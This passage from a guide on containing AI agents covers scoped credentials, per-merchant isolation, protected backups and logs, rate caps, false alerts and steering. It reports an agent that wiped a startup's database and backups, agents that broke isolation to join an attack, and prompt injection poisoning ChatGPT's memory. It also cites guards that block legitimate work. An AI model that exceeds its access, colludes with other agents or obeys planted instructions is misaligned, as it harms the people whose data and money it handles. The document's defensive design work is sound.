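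PocketOS lost its database because nobody had worked out what the credential its agent found gave access to. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that Railway offers credentials for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and can restrict a project credential to one environment, such as testing. The one the agent found covered the whole account, and Railway's setup process hadn't made the choice obvious. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the problem began in the test environment. A credential for that environment alone could not have deleted the live database.

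### Choosing the boundaries

A company should divide access so that most jobs need only one part of it. A refund normally concerns one order from one merchant, so dividing by merchant interrupts little work. Dividing by region would be simpler but would leave more money at risk. If 25 of the 40 merchants are in Europe, a credential for Europe still reaches $200,000. A regional boundary would make more sense for an agent that moves stock between warehouses in the same region.

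The company also has to decide what enforces the boundary:

| Boundary, weakest first | What blocks access to another merchant's data | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in the query | The application adds a condition, such as "merchant = 7" | Someone leaves out or changes the condition |
| Database role | The database applies rules to each login | The agent uses a login that bypasses the rules |
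| Separate database | Each login works on only one database | The agent obtains the server administrator's password |
| Separate cloud account | The cloud provider refuses credentials from other accounts | Someone grants access between accounts, or the agent obtains an organisation-wide credential |

A filter separates merchants' data only if every query includes it. If one of an application's 200 queries omits it, that query returns every merchant's orders. An agent that writes its own queries can leave the filter out by mistake, so the filter is hardly a boundary for that agent.

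With a database role, the database itself adds the condition to every query. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, always lets administrators bypass these rules and normally exempts a table's owner as well, so an agent that logs in as the owner may see every row even when the rules are switched on. Some designs use one login for all merchants and identify the current merchant in a session setting. An agent that can write its own database commands may be able to change that setting, so each instance needs its own login.

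Separate databases remove the need for a rule on each row, because merchant 7's login doesn't exist in merchant 8's database. The databases may still share a server, so an overload can affect all of them. Separate cloud accounts separate workloads more strongly, and AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* strongly recommends them as a boundary for security, billing and access.

Stronger boundaries usually cost more, since a company with 40 accounts has to maintain 40 sets of systems and permissions. AWS suggests that companies can give busy customers their own systems and let quieter ones share. The payments company could divide its merchants by risk, with separate accounts for the three largest and database roles for the other 37.

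### Issuing and testing credentials

AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* demonstrates short-lived credentials with AI agents that serve several clinics. When a doctor asks about a patient, the system works roughly as follows:

1. The doctor logs in and receives a signed token that names the clinic.
2. The agent calls a patient lookup tool through a gateway, which checks the token.
3. The tool obtains a temporary credential labelled with the clinic's name.
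4. The database compares that label with the clinic on each record and refuses requests for other clinics' records.

The agent gets a similar credential, which expires after 15 minutes, for its stored conversations. The example's document search has a weaker boundary because it relies on a filter that the search tool adds.

A label is only as reliable as the program that supplies it. In AWS's example, the role that issues credentials for stored conversations requires a clinic name but accepts any name. This is safe as long as fixed code fills in the name, but an agent that could run its own commands with the same permissions could request another clinic's credentials. The example also limits some clinics to looking up patients between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., but the agent supplies the hour itself.

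For refunds, a service outside the agent should therefore read the merchant from the order and issue the credential. The service needs access to all 40 merchants to do this, so the agent must not be able to change the service's code or choose the merchant.

Alternatively, each merchant can have a permanent role and a separate copy of the software, so no code has to narrow a broad permission for each request. AWS's *Preventing cross tenant access* warns that this can be hard to manage and may run into account limits when there are many tenants. It is practical for 40 merchants but probably not for 40,000.

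AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* recommends finding every point where a request could cross from one tenant to another. Each one needs a test. For example, a program could use merchant 7's credential to request a one-cent refund on a test order at merchant 8. The payment system must refuse that request but accept the same one on a test order at merchant 7, because otherwise a broken credential would pass the test.

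Testing each of the 40 credentials against the other 39 merchants takes 1,560 requests, or less than three minutes at ten a second. The test program should contact the payment system directly, since a refusal by the agent's own software doesn't show what would happen if the agent bypassed it. The program should also try to read other merchants' records and to use an expired credential. The company should repeat the tests whenever someone changes permissions.

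### Keeping backups and logs out of reach

If an agent can delete both the live data and the backups, one fault can leave no copy to restore from. The founder of PocketOS said the company's backups were on the same storage volume as its live database, according to TechSpot. In Abdelwahab's milder version, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. He adds that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who set up none of their own. In both versions, the customer had no backup of its own that the agent couldn't affect.

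The safest place for backups is a separate cloud account for which the agent has no credential. AWS says that separate accounts can keep mistakes and malicious activity from spreading. Software in the backup account should fetch copies of the live data with a read-only credential. If the live account has to send the copies instead, its credential should let it add files but not change or delete them. Otherwise an agent that found the credential could destroy the backups.

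Backups also copy the agent's mistakes. If an agent starts corrupting orders on Monday and staff notice on Friday, the staff need a copy from before Monday, so the company should keep copies for longer than a fault is likely to go unnoticed. The instances shouldn't be able to read the backups, because a single file with all 40 merchants' data would undo the division.

Logs need the same protection, since staff use them to work out which refunds to reverse. The gateway should write them to an account where the agent can't edit or delete anything. AWS advises companies to keep their essential security accounts in a separate organizational unit. Logs that record full requests can contain credentials, so an instance that reads another instance's logs could gain access to a second merchant.

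### When one instance fails and when all of them fail

The table shows the most the payments company can lose in a day if nobody tops up the balances and a fault continues until the money runs out or the cap is reached.

| Design | One instance fails | All instances fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all 40 merchants | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| 40 instances with one merchant each | $8,000 | $320,000 |
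| 40 instances and a shared cap of $40,000 a day | $8,000 | $40,000 |

Dividing the agent into 40 instances cuts the loss from a single failure to a fortieth, but doesn't reduce the loss when every instance fails. It can even make that loss worse, because the instances together can issue refunds faster. Under the earlier limits of 20 refunds at once and then 10 a minute, a single agent would need 2 hours and 38 minutes to issue the 1,600 refunds of $200 that empty all the balances. If each of the 40 instances has those same limits, together they can do it in two minutes, and staff need 13 minutes to stop them.

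The instances are likely to fail together because they are copies. If they share a prompt that says to refund "late orders" without defining late, they may all misread it the same way. An update to their AI model can change all 40 at once. If they also read the same returns policy, an attacker who can edit that document can reach every instance without crossing a boundary, because each one opens the file with its own valid credential.

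An agent's memory can preserve such an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions hidden in a document or website could enter ChatGPT's memory and make the app send the user's later conversations to an attacker. If 40 instances shared one memory, one poisoned entry could affect all of them. The paper recommends treating the model as untrusted and enforcing limits outside it, and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model.

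Isolation between agents can also fail. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study led by the AI evaluation group METR. The refund instances should therefore have no folder, cache or memory that they can all write to.

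The company can make joint failures less likely by rolling out changes to the prompt, model or policy document to a few merchants first. Using several models might also help, since the models in Yang and colleagues' test behaved so differently. But an ambiguous prompt could still mislead most of them.

None of this rules out a joint failure, so the instances also need a shared cap, which the gateway can enforce as it does for any group of agents. Even if only one fault in 20 hits all 40 instances, a $40,000 cap cuts the average loss per fault from $23,600 to $9,600. The cap should be in dollars, because a faulty instance with a balance of $8,000 can then use at most a fifth of it. Under a cap of 200 refunds, the same instance could use up the whole allowance on $10 refunds and block refunds for the other 39 merchants. The instances also need a shared rate limit, so that staff have time to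 react before the instances reach the cap.

### Work that has to cross the boundaries

Some jobs, such as a monthly report on refunds, involve every merchant, and developers may be tempted to give one agent access to everything. *FORTIS* (2026), a test of how agents choose skills, found a similar tendency in models, which respond to a request with several targets by choosing a tool that works across all of them, even when they could run a single-target tool once for each.

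For the monthly report, each instance can calculate its own merchant's total and write it to a separate place. An ordinary program then adds up the 40 totals. If an agent has to write commentary, it can have read-only access to the totals and no access to customers' names or messages. This limits what it can leak and keeps text planted by one merchant's customers from reaching an agent that handles all 40 merchants. The reporting agent should also have no way to send instructions back to the instances.

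Read-only access to the full records would be much riskier. An agent with that access couldn't issue a refund, but it could expose every customer's address in one report.

Moving data between systems requires write access, so the company should use a separate agent with narrow, temporary permissions. Suppose merchant 12 has 30,000 orders to move to a new database. The migration agent gets a credential that expires after four hours and lets it read merchant 12's old database and add up to 30,000 records to the new one. It can't delete anything or issue refunds.

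After the copy, a separate program compares the two databases, and staff switch merchant 12's requests to the new one. A week later, they delete the old data with a different credential. The company can then move the next merchant the same way, so a mistake in the migration affects one merchant's new copy and leaves the original intact. Moving all 40 merchants takes longer this way, and staff may be tempted to speed it up by issuing a single credential that works on every database, which would again let one faulty agent reach all the merchants' data.

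## Setting caps that legitimate bursts of work can pass

However a company divides its agents, each one still needs a rate r and a burst allowance b. To help set these limits, the company can calculate the highest values that would keep losses tolerable, and use records of past work to find the lowest values that would have let that work through. Sometimes the work needs higher limits than the tolerable loss allows.

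### From the tolerable loss

If L is the largest loss the company will accept, h the most harm one action can do and T the time needed to detect and stop a fault, the damage bound requires

b + r × T ≤ L / h

For the refund agent, with L at $30,000, h at $200 and T at 13 minutes, the burst b and the rate per minute r must keep b + 13r at or below 150. A rate of 10 a minute allows a burst of 20, and a rate of 5 allows a burst of 85. An agent that answers customers all day needs a higher rate, while one that handles occasional batches needs a larger burst.

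### From the log

For a chosen rate, the smallest burst allowance that would have admitted all past work is

b = the maximum, over all intervals, of (actions taken − r × interval length)

A program can find the burst allowance an agent needed in one pass through the log. It keeps a running total that rises by one at each action and falls steadily by r per minute, but never below zero. The highest total, rounded up, is the allowance needed. If r is 10, the total falls by 0.5 in three seconds, so four refunds in that time bring it from zero to 3.5, and the agent needed an allowance of 4.

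The log has to include exact times. If it records only counts per minute, such as 18 refunds in one minute and 25 in the next, the formula gives 43 − 20 = 23. But if the 18 came at the end of their minute and the 25 at the start of theirs, the agent needed a burst allowance of nearly 43.

If the maximum comes from a long interval, the rate is usually too low. Suppose the agent once issued 12 refunds a minute for three hours. At r = 10, allowing that work would require a burst allowance of (12 − 10) × 180 = 360, which would add $68,000 to the worst loss. Raising r to 12 would allow the same work and add only $5,200.

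### A month-end batch

Suppose the refund agent also has to process 400 refunds at a steady pace over 10 minutes at the end of each month. A limit of 10 a minute allows 100 refunds in that time, so the batch needs a burst allowance of 300 for the rest. A faulty agent could then issue 300 + 130 = 430 refunds before staff stopped it, which raises the worst loss from $30,000 to $86,000.

Changing the rate doesn't solve this. Each pair of settings below is just enough for the batch:

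| Rate per minute | Burst allowance needed | Worst loss in 13 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 350 | $83,000 |
| 10 | 300 | $86,000 |
| 20 | 200 | $92,000 |
| 30 | 100 | $98,000 |

Counting differently wouldn't help either. Any limit that allows 400 proper refunds in 10 minutes also allows 400 wrongful ones, worth up to $80,000, if it can't tell them apart. All 400 would go through before staff could stop them, because staff need 13 minutes. The company has to change something other than the two settings.

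### Making room for the batch

The simplest change is to queue the batch. With the original limits, the gateway can release 20 refunds at once and then 10 a minute, so the batch takes 38 minutes instead of 10. If ordinary customers also request three refunds a minute and go first, it takes about 54 minutes. The worst loss stays at $30,000 if whoever stops the agent also freezes the queue. Queuing is probably the best choice when nobody is waiting for the money that hour.

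If the batch can't wait, the company can put small refunds in a separate class. Suppose 360 of the 400 refunds just correct delivery charges, and each is $20 or less. A limit for that class with b = 260 and r = 10 would admit them, with a worst loss of $20 × 390 = $7,800. The other 40 fit within a limit of b = 20 and r = 5, with a worst loss of $17,000. The combined worst loss is $24,800. The gateway must assign the class based on the amount, since a faulty agent could label a $200 refund as small.

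A pre-approved allowance raises the limit only when the company expects the batch. For example, a manager could approve 280 extra permits that expire after 15 minutes. The worst loss would be $86,000 during those 15 minutes but would remain $30,000 for the rest of the month. A batch is also a likely time for a bulk mistake, because one error in preparing it can affect hundreds of orders.

Tying the extra permits to a list of orders is safer. A separate program checks the 400 orders against the returns records, and the gateway then allows one refund for each, up to the amount owed. The agent can't use these permits for any other order. If eight entries on the list are wrong, they add at most $1,600 to the ordinary worst loss. The allowance should still expire, so that nobody has to remember to remove it.

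If the burst allowance stays at 300, faster detection doesn't help, because an agent can use the whole allowance at once and could lose $60,000 before even an instant alarm took effect. Faster detection can reduce the worst loss if the company replaces the large burst with a higher rate. With b = 20 and r = 40, the batch goes through at its normal pace, and the worst loss is $30,000 if staff can detect and stop a fault within 3 minutes 15 seconds, or $108,000 if they still take 13 minutes.

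Three minutes is ambitious for many companies. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. About 90% of the IT leaders surveyed were confident of finding rogue agents, but only 26% expected to be able to gauge the effects within minutes. When the security company CrowdStrike launched an emergency stop for agents, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, similarly argued in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

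Finally, the company can reduce the harm of each action. To stay within $30,000 with 430 possible refunds, it has to cap each one at $69. If 20 of the month-end refunds are larger, an employee who spends two minutes on each can handle them in 40 minutes. The company could also hold every batch payment for an hour before the money leaves. Staff who found the fault within that hour could cancel all the wrongful payments.

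### From a trial to enforcement

A company can introduce a new cap in six steps:

1. Log without enforcing. The gateway records each action the new cap would have refused but lets it through. Any older, looser caps stay in force, because a log-only cap gives no protection. The trial should cover at least one month-end and, if possible, one busy season.
2. Examine several window lengths. The busiest second, minute, hour and day can fall on different dates, and a cap on one says little about the others.
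3. Separate the types of action. If an agent makes 500 order lookups for every 10 refunds, a combined cap loose enough for the lookups hardly limits the refunds.
4. Set two thresholds. A soft threshold, a little above the normal peak in the log, alerts staff. A hard threshold, no higher than the tolerable loss permits, refuses the action.
5. Enforce the cap on a few agents first, then on the rest.
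6. Review each refusal. Staff decide whether the action was proper and record which limit blocked it. If proper refunds keep reaching the same limit, they need a different class or a planned allowance.

A log-only trial can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) evaluates an auditing method on recorded runs and notes that this overstates security, because a live agent might find a way around the block. It notes that recorded runs also understate useful work, because blocked tasks count as failed even though a live agent might adapt. With a rate limit, many refused refunds would go through a few seconds later, so refusals in the trial will outnumber the customers who would have gone without a refund. The small group in step 5 gives a better estimate.

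### What past logs leave out

A new agent has no log of its own. Records from the staff it replaces can indicate its daily total, but they may understate its bursts. If six employees each handle one refund every two minutes, their log never shows more than about three a minute, while the agent might clear the whole morning's queue at 9 a.m.

A log collected under an existing cap can also miss demand above that cap. If the old limit was 10 refunds a minute, the log may show no minute with more than 10 completed refunds, even on days when the agent needed 30 a minute. The gateway therefore has to record refused requests as well.

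Logs can also include actions that should not have happened. If a retry loop once issued 250 duplicate refunds in five minutes, the formula gives a burst allowance of at least 200, which would let the same loop through again. Someone should check the few intervals that produce the highest values and remove any such actions from the data before setting the cap.

Chen and colleagues, who give each subtask its own token budget, try to avoid these problems by estimating budgets only from harmless runs that finished and whose results the software could verify. They treat an interrupted run as evidence only that the task needs at least as many tokens as the run used. They also test the estimate on tasks left out of the calculation. The estimate stays fixed once the system is in use and applies only to the model and tool versions they have checked.

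Their method gives no figure if there are too few past tasks. It needs at least 19 to set a budget meant to be too low for only 5% of tasks, and at least 99 for 1%. Even then, they don't claim a statistical guarantee. A year of refund logs contains only 12 month-ends, so a company can't use them to estimate with much confidence how many refunds an unusually busy month-end would bring. It would do better to ask the finance department how many to expect.

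### False trips across a fleet

A cap that wrongly refuses work in only one of every 1,000 one-minute windows still causes an average of 1.44 false trips per agent per day, because a day has 1,440 such windows. With 50 agents, that is 72 false trips a day.

| Share of windows with a false trip | One agent | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.44 a day | 72 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 a week | 7.2 a day |
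| 1 in 100,000 | 5 a year | 5 a week |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1 a year | 1 a week |

If staff need 10 minutes to examine each false trip, 72 false trips a day take 12 hours of staff time. The trips may also happen together, since a busy Monday morning can push all 50 agents over their caps at once.

Setting a cap that trips so rarely takes a lot of data. A single agent produces about 525,600 one-minute windows a year, so a year's log would contain roughly one 1-in-500,000 event. Fifty similar agents produce about as many windows in a week, but a week's log contains no seasonal peaks and perhaps no month-end.

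If a real fault occurs once a month and there are 72 false trips a day, staff see about 2,160 false alerts for each real fault. They will probably start to clear the alerts without reading them, much as people approve permission prompts. Raising the cap is the easiest way to stop the alerts. Eight increases of 10% raise the refund agent's cap from 10 to 21 refunds a minute and its worst loss from $30,000 to about $60,000, although each increase looks minor. Whoever approves an increase should therefore see the new worst loss as well as the new rate.

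Staff can also switch off a cap that blocks legitimate work, or send urgent work by another route. The security company Check Point warns that users may work around controls that interrupt work too readily, according to the Finnish technology news site ETN.

### How much useful work strict limits block

Wang and colleagues ran the closest test of task success under different caps, a contest in which every model in the main comparison solved more programming problems with the larger budget. Most other studies test guards, which are programs that decide which actions an agent may take, and don't vary the number of actions. They still show how much work a badly fitted rule can block.

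*LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a rule that let agents read data but not change it, in effect a cap of zero on changes. Overall, success on tasks without an attack fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom tasks, which rarely require a change, it stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A cap that has little effect on one kind of work can therefore severely disrupt another, which supports setting a separate cap for each type of action.

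Stricter guards also leave agents less able to recover. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared two guards on agents that use tools:

| | Tool-Guard | PG-Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checked calls blocked | 7.1% | 32.2% |
| Ordinary tasks with at least one block | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Tasks with a block that still ended safely | 91.7% | 64.6% |

Some of the blocks in ordinary tasks were not false trips, because an agent can attempt something unauthorised without being under attack.

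A guard that stops more attacks can also let more legitimate work through. In *CT0* (2026), a study of AI models for cybersecurity, one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 23 to 13 out of 32. Another guard allowed only two attacks and still let the agent complete 22 tasks. The samples are small, but the guards differ enough to make testing several designs worthwhile.

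A company that measures overruns should also measure completed work. When Khan set a spending ceiling below the minimum that the budget program had to reserve, the program did not start, so it never overspent. Khan also tested different safety margins on the cost estimates in 75 runs. None led to overspending, but tripling the margin halved the efficiency with which the program used its reserved money, from 60% to 30%.

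### Caps that adjust automatically

A fixed cap needs regular reviews as a business grows. An adaptive cap follows recent activity, much as a stock's price band follows recent prices, so it can rise along with a slowly growing fault. Suppose an agent's weekly refunds are capped at 2.5 times their average over the previous four weeks. A fault that makes refunds grow by 50% a week never reaches the cap, because the average rises too. After eight weeks, the agent issues more than 25 times as many refunds per week as at the start.

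The company can prevent this by letting the cap adapt only below a fixed maximum, calculated from the loss it can tolerate. It can also limit automatic increases to, say, 10% a month and leave any week that staff haven't reviewed out of the calculation. Real growth beyond that would need a person's approval.

Automatic reductions are safer because they can only lower the damage bound. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, notes that strict rules may block harmless but unusual work, and gives this as a reason for rules that tighten only under uncertainty or suspected attack. For example, the gateway could cut the refund limit from 10 a minute to two when the share of refunds without a returned item doubles. However, a few customers making odd requests could then slow refunds for everyone, so the reduction should end once staff have looked at the cause.

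### Steering the agent to a safer action

A refusal can end useful work even when the agent had a safe way to continue. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system for programming agents. Reviewers examined 300 runs and found that the system's interventions caused the agent to leave legitimate work unfinished in 55 of them. The paper identifies getting the agent to continue safely after a block as the main remaining problem.

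Steering means blocking an action and offering the agent a safer one. *OSGuard* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, describes a typical sequence. A second AI model receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action. If this model judges the action unsafe or unrelated to the task, the software blocks it. The agent receives a short reason and proposes another action from the same state.

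Check Point argues that steering should be the usual response and an emergency stop the last resort. In its view, an agent that an attacker has taken over needs an immediate automatic stop, but the much more common case is an agent that pursues its task too eagerly and only needs redirecting. ETN reports that in Check Point's own experiments, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking the action, and agents finished their tasks nearly as often as with no defence.

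Check Point sells AI security products, and ETN's account gives no figures. According to ETN, the experiments took place in a research setting and did not test a commercial product. The academic paper *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support. Its method tracks how data moves through an agent's work, checks it against written rules, and, when the agent breaks one, returns advice specific to the rule and situation. On the AgentDyn test tasks, an agent using this method completed more tasks than an undefended one, and no attack succeeded.

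These experiments concern unsafe actions, so the results may not apply as well to an agent that has only reached a cap. But the method is easy to adapt. When the refund agent uses up its burst allowance, the gateway could tell it to add the remaining orders to the evening queue. Legitimate refunds would go out a few hours late, and staff could remove wrongful ones before they were paid.

The alternative needs its own limit, because a faulty agent that the gateway steers from card refunds to store credit could give away $200 of credit as easily as $200 in cash. The agent may also ignore the advice, so the hard cap has to stay in place. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, similarly recommends a separate gateway policy for cases where steering isn't enough.
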